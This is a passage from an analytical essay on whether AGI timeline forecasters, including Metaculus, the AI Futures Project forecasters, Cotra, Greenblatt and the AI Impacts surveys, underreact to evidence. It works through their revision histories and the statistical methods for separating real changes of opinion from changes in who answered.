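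This doesn't follow, because adding two medians doesn't generally give the median of the total. Both waits have long tails. The quartiles for the gap to superintelligence were 9 and 135 months, and those for weak AGI were April 2026 and May 2031. If we fit a skewed (lognormal) curve to each wait and assume that the two are independent, the median date for superintelligence is around the end of 2033, which is slightly later than June 2033 and so removes the contradiction.

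If a later weak AGI always means a longer gap afterwards, the medians can be added and the contradiction returns. Most people would probably expect some connection, since slow progress before weak AGI suggests slow progress after it. The forecasts were therefore probably somewhat inconsistent, but the quartiles aren't enough to prove it. Whatever the connection, they imply only that superintelligence has at least a 50% chance of arriving by August 2042, and a general-AI median of 2033 easily satisfies that.

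Any inconsistency in the Metaculus forecasts has shrunk. In the 2026 reading, the two AGI medians were 38 months apart and the gap to superintelligence was 28 months. Most of this change came from the general-AI median moving earlier. Different people may also be answering each question. The superintelligence question had 357 forecasters and the general-AI question about 1,900, so the community medians could be inconsistent even if each forecaster's own answers were consistent.

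### Whose forecasts are these?

The number of people forecasting weak AGI rose from 284 in March 2022 to 354 in mid-April and 747 by spring 2023, so more than half of the 747 joined during the sharp shortening of timelines. The 2025 lengthening has the same problem. Between February and August, 242 people joined the general-AI question and the median date moved two years further out. If no earlier forecaster had updated, these new forecasters would have held about 95% of the weight.

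Who takes part can affect the median forecast as much as several years of news. At the end of October 2022, when the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040, a group of superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-range questions) gave a median of 2060 for similar criteria, according to Hadshar. Their criteria replaced the robotics requirement with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which should have made them easier to meet. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. If more of these people joined each time AI was in the news, the median would have moved earlier even if no one changed their mind.

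The Metaculus medians moved later in 2021, much earlier in 2022, and in both directions since. This counts against the idea that forecasters shortened their timelines by a steady and predictable amount each year. But the community median can't establish underreaction, because it doesn't show whether the same people changed their forecasts. A tester would need the forecasts of members who answered both before and after April 2022, to compare each person's later answer with their earlier one.

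## What individual forecasters' revision histories show

A community median can move because new people join, but a person's published history shows whether that person changed their mind. Two of the longest histories belong to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster. Both work at the AI Futures Project, which is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Their forecast dates for AGI first moved earlier by decades, then later by a few years during 2025, then earlier again in 2026.

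### Two histories

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median AGI dates both men have given since 2018. It defines AGI as top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of each table comes from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians earlier by about a year and a half.

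| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| Nov 2020 | 2030 | The "point of no return" |
| Aug 2021 and early 2022 | 2029 | AGI, as he recalled it later |
| Dec 2022 | 2027 | AGI |
| Nov 2023 | 2027 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs |
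| Jan 2024 to Jan 2025 | 2027 | AGI |
| Feb 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| Aug 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI |
| Nov 2025 | 2030 | AGI |
| Jan 2026 | Dec 2030 | TED-AI |
| Apr 2026 | About mid-2029 | TED-AI |

| Date of forecast | Lifland's median | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Roughly matched another forecaster's view |
| Jul 2022 | 2050 | AI beat his expectations on two benchmarks |
| Jan 2024 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4, and perhaps Ajeya Cotra's revision |
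| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
| Dec 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the group's model, and a research benchmark |
| Apr 2025 | 2031 | The finished model |
| Jul 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and signs that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| Nov 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| Jan 2026 | Jan 2035 | The new model, with his own adjustments |
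| Apr 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

When a forecaster named only a year, the group placed the median in the middle of that year. On that convention, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about three and a half years during 2025, and Lifland's moved as far in the nine months from April. With a constant hazard and no news, Kokotajlo's median would have moved by one year and Lifland's by nine months, so the passage of time explains only a small part of the change.

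The passage of time also matters when a forecaster's median doesn't change. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025. With a constant hazard, it would have moved to 2029 over those two years. Keeping it at 2027 was consistent only if he had thought AGI very unlikely before 2025, or if he had seen enough evidence of faster progress to offset two years without AGI.

### Figures that don't measure the same thing

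The early entries overstate how much is known about these forecasts. In 2018 Kokotajlo told Metaculus that human-level AI had a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised this to 40%. The group guessed that the corresponding medians were 2070 and 2050. His percentages are better data than those guesses. Moving from 30% to 40% requires evidence only about 1.6 times as likely if human-level AI will arrive by 2040 as if it won't, so the revision seems much less dramatic than a twenty-year shift in the median.

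Kokotajlo's next revision, from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, changed the event being forecast. The November figure of 2030 was for the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out, and this could come before AGI. A tester should therefore drop that revision. His timeline still shortens without it, because he later recalled an AGI median of 2029 for August 2021, but the resulting 21-year drop compares an inferred figure with a remembered one.

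Lifland's first entry is also a recollection. He said in 2022 that his earlier view had been close to that of Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker, who gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. In July 2022 Lifland put the chance by 2036 at about 20%. By mid-2024 his median was 2035, so his chance for 2036 had passed 50%. If the definitions are close enough to compare, a rational forecaster who starts just above 10% has at most roughly a one-in-five chance of ever reaching 50%. For Kokotajlo, who started at 30% for 2040, the chance of ever reaching 90% is at most one in three. Neither change is very surprising, although Lifland's median fell by 25 years and Kokotajlo's by 43.

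### The updates of 2026

By 2026 the AI Futures Project was also forecasting the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the difference came from a change in the modelling, as the new model assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

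In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Both forecasters had thought this horizon was doubling every five and a half months. After seeing new models and METR's revised measurements, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks a model must complete with 80% reliability before he would expect an automated coder, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

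The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), moved the coder medians about half a year earlier, to November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. It also added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Both methods gave dates close to those from time horizons, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident.

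They also specified that their forecasts now assumed AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some of them had already been forecasting on that basis, although the group's documents had implied the opposite. Adding this assumption could change a forecast considerably. Suppose someone sees a 40% chance of an automated coder by 2030 and a 20% chance of a slowdown that would certainly delay it past that date. Assuming no slowdown raises their forecast to 40/80, or 50%. The August shift was small enough that such a change could account for all of it.

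In November the group turned to another milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. An AI company with this system would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected it to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down much, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

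A tester can't subtract the August median for an automated coder from a November date for a superhuman researcher, but the direction of the revision is still clear. In August, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, which implies roughly 19% before 2028. TED-AI is much harder to build, so he must have thought it less likely than that to arrive before 2028. In November, he apparently gave it at least a 35% chance.

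### Ten moves in three runs

Lifland moved his median earlier five times, later twice, and then earlier in each of the three 2026 updates that followed January's. These ten moves form only three runs of consecutive moves in the same direction. If each move's direction were an independent fair coin toss, three or fewer runs would occur about 9% of the time.

The 9% depends on which updates a tester counts as moves. Lifland's November 2025 forecast was "2035", which the group reads as the middle of that year, and his January forecast was the beginning of 2035. Counting that difference as a move makes eleven moves in three runs and lowers the probability to about 5%. If the tester instead drops the August and November updates, because the condition changed in one and the milestone in the other, eight moves remain and the probability is 23%.

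A fair coin is only a rough baseline for the direction of revisions, because a rational forecaster's median can be more likely to move one way than the other. Time without AGI moves the median later, but a long tail of late dates in the forecast can make a move earlier more likely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, expected AI progress on longer tasks to speed up sharply at some point. He noted that if this had happened exactly when he expected, he would still have moved his AGI date earlier, because his forecast had included the possibility of a very long wait. More than half of the possible outcomes would therefore have shortened his timeline.

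The usual runs test avoids part of this problem by taking as given the number of moves towards earlier dates and the number towards later ones. If eight moves towards earlier dates and two towards later dates came in random order, three runs or fewer would occur 22% of the time. Lifland's record therefore gives little evidence of momentum once the test accounts for most of his moves being towards earlier dates.

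Lifland moved his forecast from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024 because of an early version of the group's model, then to 2031 in April 2025 because of the finished model. He should have moved all the way to 2031 in December if he could tell from the draft where the finished model would end up, but he had no reason to if the later changes to the model surprised him. A tester would need the drafts to determine which was the case.

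If Kokotajlo's last two forecasts before April count as the same date, he also has ten moves in three runs, with four earlier, then three later, then three earlier. Multiplying the two probabilities together would be wrong because the two men share an office and a model and follow the same news.

### The November surprise

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than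 4%.

If the evidence really was that surprising, a large revision was the correct response. One of the group's methods comes close to textbook conditionalizing. They kept only the simulated histories from their existing August model that matched METR's estimate, and looked at when those histories produced a superhuman AI researcher. The median was February 2027. A forecaster could therefore have used the August model to calculate the response to this news in advance.

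Some invented numbers show how lopsided such a forecast can be. In August, a forecaster gives 25% to a superhuman researcher before 2028. They think there is a 4% chance of news that would take them to 90%. Without that news they should go to 22.3%, because

0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 22.3% = 25%

They will almost certainly drift down by less than 3 points but might jump by 65. Neither outcome would show that they had updated badly.

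It is harder to say whether 4% was reasonable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters should have known better. When the report came out, he wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the METR finding was already obvious. Nine days later, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that many of the November updates looked like people "fixing their failure to update previously". He asked why anybody needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own acceleration.

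A tester can partly check this charge, because the forecasters wrote down what they knew in August. Anthropic's surveys of its own staff suggested that AI's effect on coding speed had grown from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Kokotajlo used 2 times, because he thought employees probably overestimated the effect and an earlier METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2 times. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and by July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. In April they had mentioned that some company researchers expected automated AI research sooner than they did, and said they put only a little weight on such claims.

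The forecasters had seen evidence for earlier dates and discounted it, which is consistent with underreaction. But discounting people's reports of their own productivity is usually sensible, and coding four times faster doesn't make research four times faster, because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. One discount that proved too large doesn't show that these forecasters habitually discount too much. In 2025 Kokotajlo made the opposite mistake, and by November he was saying that events were going somewhat slower than his scenario.

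The November revision arguably went too far. Someone who gave a 1.7-fold speed-up a 4% chance would need evidence 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without it to reach even odds. METR's estimate, with a range starting at 1.3 times, is probably weaker evidence than that. Treating 1.7 as roughly correct makes sense only if the forecasters already had serious doubts about the model that produced the 4%. They do seem to have had doubts, since they had always adjusted the model's output in their published forecasts, and in November they listed possible reasons why the model had been wrong.

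Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first endorsed METR's findings on how fast AI was automating AI research, but came to think that people were updating too quickly. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate AI research, but doubt that it will then soon outdo experts in every other field, where data may be slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence about that doubt, so it shouldn't change their minds about superintelligence. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

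Based on the record, I think surprising evidence was probably the main cause of the November revision, with some underreaction before it. The group's next few updates should help test this. If they had underreacted, their dates will tend to keep moving earlier even in quiet months, and if they overreacted in November, some of the change will reverse.

### Cotra and Greenblatt

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors gave a median of 2050, according to the AI Futures Project, and two years later she moved to 2040. She attributed this change mostly to thinking and talking with people, not to events. In spring 2026 her median was early 2030 for "AI research parity", the point at which an AI company would lose more by going back to the AI of 2020 than by firing all its human researchers. This is a different milestone from the one in her 2020 report, so the three dates don't form a single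 series.

A forecast she made on 14 January 2026 gives a cleaner test. She predicted the longest time horizon that AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the release of a model that managed about five. (The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.)

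A lognormal curve fitted to Cotra's January median and 80th percentile gives about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours. A rational forecaster who starts at 1% has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%. A rise from 1% to 50% would be much stronger evidence of a fault than anything in the AGI medians, but the 1% depends on the choice of curve. Her percentiles alone imply only that the chance was below 20%, and a rational forecaster who starts at 20% has at most a 40% chance of ever reaching 50%.

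If Cotra's forecast was at fault, her range may have been too narrow. Forecasters with overly narrow ranges get large surprises in both directions, so a tester could predict that their revisions will be large, but not their direction. The model that gave METR's result a 4% probability may also have had too narrow a range. However, Cotra's title suggests that she had underestimated AI before, which makes a bias in one direction more plausible.

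Greenblatt's forecasts went down and came back up. In his August 2025 post for Redwood Research, he lowered the chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that by spring he had raised the 15% to just under 30%. More exactly, he gave perhaps 26% for full automation and 30% for AI research parity, which is somewhat easier to reach.

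On one definition, Greenblatt's forecasts were 25%, 15% and 26%. After fourteen months he was almost back where he started, though the last revision alone might suggest he had been underestimating AI all along. He raised his forecast in 2026 because several models in a row had beaten his expectations and he had seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years. He had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's usual tasks, and it now looked closer to twenty times longer.

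Some of the movement was probably noise. Greenblatt described his guesses as unstable, and said he had moved a moderate amount towards longer timelines in one week just by thinking about the question. Such noise makes revisions reverse, which could hide a tendency to underreact.

### Fifteen forecasters

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares fifteen sources that had each published at least two forecasts with dates and some measure of uncertainty. The sources are thirteen people, the Metaculus median and FutureSearch itself, which sells AI research and forecasting tools. The people include Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra, Greenblatt, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis.

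- Between 2023 and early 2025 most of them moved to earlier dates. Tamay Besiroglu was an exception.
- During 2025 most of those who revised moved later, including Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd moved earlier.
- Between January and April 2026 everyone who revised moved earlier.

The comparison is useful because it follows the same people, but it is too coarse for the tests. FutureSearch rounded the forecasts to four dates, so a revision from January 2026 can appear under late 2025. The definitions also differ, and the author calls some of the matches a stretch. People who saw no reason to change their forecast may not have published a new one, which makes agreement among those who revised more likely.

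The fifteen forecasters follow the same news, so their revisions provide far fewer than fifteen independent tests. The record is closer to three shared moves (earlier, later, then earlier again) than to dozens of separate ones, and because those moves change direction twice, they are no evidence of steady drift.

The author ends by saying that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update, but admits to feeling able to. The author doesn't name the direction, but presumably expected to move earlier again, since everyone had just moved their forecasts earlier. Like Carlsmith, the author treats such feelings as a reason to update now.

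The remark correctly predicted the direction of other people's revisions. The AI Futures forecasters moved their forecasts to earlier dates in August and November, and the Metaculus median for general AI also moved earlier during 2026. But these revisions largely shared the same causes, so they amount to one correct guess between two options, earlier or later. The same guess made a year earlier could easily have failed, as Greenblatt's reversal shows.

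### Common news or mutual influence

Shared news is enough to explain why these forecasts moved in the same direction in early 2026, even if the forecasters didn't influence one another. Cotra, Greenblatt and the AI Futures forecasters all cited Claude Opus 4.6 and said that progress in coding had exceeded their expectations.

But these forecasters acknowledge that they influence each other. Lifland thinks he moved from 2038 to 2035 partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines. In 2021 he had deliberately resisted such influence because he thought the field attracts people who expect AGI soon. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing, though he suspected events had already prepared him to accept it. That August, a day after a conversation with Greenblatt, he gave the end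 of 2029 as his median and said he agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's views. A year later he chose a slower growth rate for AI's effect on coding, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

Much of this influence brings forecasts closer together. Lifland's companions drew him towards earlier dates, while Lifland and Greenblatt drew Kokotajlo towards later ones. The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians shrank from 31 years in 2021 to three in April 2025, mostly because Lifland moved. But moving towards the middle of a group can't explain why everyone turned in the same direction, so the forecasters must also have seen the same news or followed the same leader.

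The modelling work of 2024 and 2025 also shows that the same work can move forecasters in opposite directions. The group's first model led Lifland to move his forecast earlier, from 2035 to 2031, while the argument behind one version of it led Kokotajlo to move his later, from 2027 to 2028. They had started on opposite sides of what the work suggested. They would not have moved towards each other if both had only been following a trend.

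The 2025 shift is harder to attribute to one piece of news. Kokotajlo revised his forecast in February, Lifland in July and Greenblatt in August. Their reasons ranged from errors in a model to a year less extraordinary than it might have been. They could have moved at different times because they were slow to learn from the same disappointing progress, or because they were persuaded one by one in conversation.

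The November 2026 revisions came much closer together. METR's report appeared on 5 November and the AI Futures update on the 10th. On the 13th, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced that he now expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought it was probably most of a decade away. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that by the 19th, the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

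The forecasters may each have been responding to METR's report, but this sequence would look much the same if Patel and Sentinel had followed the AI Futures Project. Patel gave AI's rapid advance in mathematics as a major reason for his revision, which suggests that he wasn't only copying. But he had also interviewed Paul Christiano, an influential AI safety researcher who predicted very rapid progress soon. To separate the effect of METR's report from that of other people's forecasts, a tester would need forecasts that people made after reading the report but before seeing anyone else's revision.

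## Testing surveys that ask different people each time

Few forecasters have long published histories, and most of those few think about AGI for a living. Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of ordinary AI researchers, but they usually question new people each time. When the average forecast changes between two surveys, the change may come partly from people revising their views and partly from a difference in who answered.

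### Three parts of a change

Suppose that a survey asks for the probability of AGI by a fixed date, and a later survey asks again. Some people would answer both if invited (stayers), some only the earlier one (leavers) and some only the later one (joiners). Let S₁ and S₂ be the stayers' average probability in the two surveys, L₁ the leavers' average in the earlier one and J₂ the joiners' average in the later one. If leavers make up a share ℓ of the earlier respondents and joiners a share j of the later ones, then

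change in the average = (S₂ − S₁) + [j(J₂ − S₂) − ℓ(L₁ − S₁)] + sampling error

Only the stayers' revision, S₂ − S₁, shows how people update. The terms in square brackets are the effect of the change in who answered. Sampling error arises because each survey questions only some of the people who would have replied.

For example, suppose the stayers' average forecast rises from 35% to 40%. Leavers made up 20% of the earlier respondents and averaged 30%, while joiners make up 25% of the later respondents and average 60%. Ignoring sampling error, the survey average rises from 34% to 45%, but only 5 of those 11 points come from people revising their forecasts. A tester who has only the two survey averages can't separate those revisions from the effect of the change in respondents.

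The part in brackets can be large because experts disagree so much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Some groups are also more eager to answer than others. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports that 72 of the 170 respondents to a well-known 2012–2013 survey had attended a conference on AGI and were the group most enthusiastic about taking part, while only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI.

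### How a median can move ten years when nobody changes their mind

Five people answer a survey, and their median dates for AGI are 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2070. The group's median is 2050. The next year, the person who said 2070 doesn't reply, and a new person says 2030. The dates are now 2030, 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2060, so the group's median is 2040, although nobody has changed their mind.

Replacing one respondent can also shift an average of probabilities. If one of five respondents gave 25% to AGI by 2045 and their replacement gives 75%, the average rises by 10 points, which is one fifth of the 50-point difference between them. This effect is easy to calculate, while the effect on the median depends on where everybody else's answers fall.

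Averages are also easier to relate to individual revisions. When the same people answer twice, the change in their average probability equals the average of their revisions, but the same isn't true of medians. If three people change their forecasts from 2040, 2050 and 2060 to 2042, 2044 and 2062, the group's median moves six years earlier, even though two of the three forecasts moved later.

The probabilities being compared need to be for the same calendar date, but many surveys don't ask about fixed dates. The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers asked half their respondents how likely human-level AI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Those periods ended in 2026, 2036 and 2056 for the 2016 survey, but in 2032, 2042 and 2062 for the 2022 survey, so a tester has to estimate the probabilities for a common date.

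### Four partial repairs

The most direct fix is to survey some of the earlier respondents again. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) did this in 2019 by recontacting the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Of the 84 who replied, the researchers could match 49 to usable forecasts from both years. The combined median for those 49 moved from 2062 to 2076. By comparison, it was 2060 for a new sample of 289 researchers and 2058 for all the 2016 respondents.

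Taken literally, these figures mean that the researchers who answered twice moved their forecasts 14 years later, while other changes almost cancelled this shift in the full samples. One such change was an easier question, which asked the new sample when machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker, rather than every task. But 49 people are too few to establish much. If their dates were spread evenly over 80 years, the median would have a margin of error of about 11 years either way. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change overall. When they analysed the two ways of asking separately, one test gave a p-value of 0.03 and the other 0.86.

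The people who reply twice may also differ from those who don't. Among the 2016 respondents, 14% of those who replied again had an undergraduate degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. In the 2019 sample, researchers educated in Asia expected human-level AI much sooner than those educated in North America.

A tester can correct for a difference like this by reweighting, which means calculating what the later average would have been if each group had kept its earlier share. Suppose researchers educated in Asia give a 45% chance of AGI by 2047 and everyone else gives 30%. If the Asian-educated share rises from 30% to 50%, the overall average rises from 34.5% to 37.5%. Restoring the 30% share returns the average to 34.5%. Reweighting works only for traits that the survey recorded, and only if the new members of each group resemble the old ones. The tester should also use only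 traits that AI news can't change. Reweighting by how much people have thought about AGI may remove a real revision, because an impressive model can make people think more about AGI and change their forecasts.

In 1985 the economist Angus Deaton proposed following cohorts, such as everyone born in a particular decade, when no survey has followed individuals. For AI researchers, a cohort could be everyone who began a PhD between 2010 and 2014. Different members answer each time, but the cohort's averages form a series like one person's record. The average of 50 people whose probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 points has a standard error of about 4 points. Deaton's method corrects for this sampling error, which would otherwise make revisions seem to reverse. The cohort's potential members also have to stay the same, and in a survey of conference authors they change as people stop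 publishing.

Bootstrapping measures the sampling error of a median. The tester draws respondents at random from the survey, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and calculates its median. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these medians give a confidence interval. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions and kept each forecaster's three answers together when resampling, since they are related. They also shuffled forecasts between the two surveys at random to see how often this produced a difference as large as the observed one. Neither method can detect a change in who answered. A survey of 10,000 people would have a very narrow confidence interval even if all of them were enthusiasts.

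### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run the longest series of this kind. Its surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents must consider what is feasible, ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and assume that science continues without major disruption. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

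| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors invited | NeurIPS and ICML | Half of those at NeurIPS and ICML | Six conferences and journals |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

For the headline dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year by which the average probability reaches 50%. A tester can therefore treat the result as an average probability for a fixed date. But Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting and averaging require judgement. Zhang and colleagues fitted similar curves to the 2016 answers but combined them differently, and got 2058 instead of 2061. That three-year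 difference is three times the change between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

### Six still years and one fast one

The 50% date moved only one year between 2016 and 2022, but it should have moved later as time passed without HLMI. The no-news dates below assume a constant hazard between the published 10% and 50% points, with the first 10% of the probability spread evenly.

| Chance of HLMI | 2016 survey | No-news date for 2022 | 2022 survey | No-news date for 2023 | 2023 survey |
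|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2029 | 2030 | 2027 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2060 | 2061 | 2047 |

In 2022, the 10% date was exactly where the passage of time alone would have put it, and the 50% date was about five years earlier than its no-news value. Five years is probably an overestimate, because the no-news formula applies to one person's forecast, not to a group's average. Suppose half the respondents in 2016 gave HLMI an 80% chance of arriving by 2061, including 13% by 2022, and the other half gave it a 20% chance, with none of that by 2022. Without news, the first half should drop to 77% in 2022 and the second half should stay at 20%, so the average should fall from 50% to 48.5%. Applying the formula to the group's average gives 46.5%.

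Either way, the average probability of HLMI by 2060 rose by roughly 2 to 4 points relative to the no-news path over those six years. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the change would be 2.3 points, so sampling error could easily explain the rise.

The change between 2022 and 2023 was much larger. On the same curves, respondents in 2022 put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at about 36%. Fourteen months without news should have lowered this to 35%, but the 2023 respondents gave 50%. The standard deviation of a set of probabilities can't exceed 50 points, so with these sample sizes the standard error can't exceed 2.6 points. Even at that maximum, the 15-point rise is nearly six standard errors.

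Grace and colleagues also tested the shift among the half of their respondents who had named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. After dropping the most extreme answers, they found that the average time until a 50% chance had shortened by 12.5 years (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). Because the surveys were more than a year apart, the date itself moved about 11 years earlier. The other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead, which consistently produces later dates. In 2023 their 50% point was 34 years away, compared with 17 for those who named years. Even 34 years was less than the 37 years for both halves combined in 2022.

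### Did different people answer in 2023?

The 2023 survey added authors from four more conferences and journals, but this can't explain the shift. The 50% dates of the old and new groups differed by only a quarter of a year. About 42% of respondents had not published at NeurIPS or ICML, so including them moved the date by roughly 0.42 × 0.25, or a tenth of a year.

Region makes more difference. In 2023, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they made up 39% of those who gave both an HLMI forecast and a region. But if their share had grown by 10 percentage points since 2022, the date would have moved by only about a year. Differences in seniority are also unlikely to explain the shift, since Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor citation count significantly affected HLMI forecasts.

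People who expected HLMI soon may have become more likely to answer after the release of ChatGPT. If, for example, half the field gives 10% to HLMI by 2047 and half gives 60%, the average is 35%. To raise it to 50% without anyone changing their mind, the optimists would have to be four times as likely to respond as the others. That seems implausible, because the invitations described the survey's subject only vaguely and offered $50 for answering. AI Impacts sent them to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

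Still, who answers can matter a lot. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, mostly people with a few years' experience in AI, who considered the same "every task" definition. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years earlier than the 2023 survey's date of 2047. Some of that gap may reflect later news, but a survey that recruited many such people would report much shorter timelines than the 2023 survey did.

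The 13-year shift was therefore probably a real change of opinion among machine-learning researchers. It also fits the Metaculus record, where the median date for general AI moved earlier by about nine years between October 2022 and spring 2023.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods mentions a fourth round, held in 2024, whose results were still forthcoming as of October 2025. If some people who answered in 2022 or 2023 answered again in 2024, comparing their answers would show directly how much they had revised their forecasts.

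### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

Other respondents, chosen at random, estimated the date of full automation of labour, when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the answers to the two questions were decades apart.

| 50% date | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
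|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 77 | 104 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered the occupation question had first considered four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing such a job may have made full automation seem further away.

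The gap makes it hard to take either date literally, but it matters less for measuring revisions if the wording stays the same. We can then check the revisions to one date against the revisions to the other. In 2022, the occupation date was about 20 years later than its no-news value based on the 2016 survey, while the task date was slightly earlier than its own. If researchers had really changed their minds about AI, both dates should have moved in the same direction. Only 97 people answered the occupation question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so these movements were probably mostly noise.

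Both dates were earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations. In terms of probability, the two shifts were about the same size. On the same kind of curve as before, the 2022 respondents gave about a 36% chance of full automation of occupations by 2116, and the 2023 respondents gave 50%. That is a rise of 14 points, compared with 15 for tasks. The occupation date moved further because its probability was spread over many more years.

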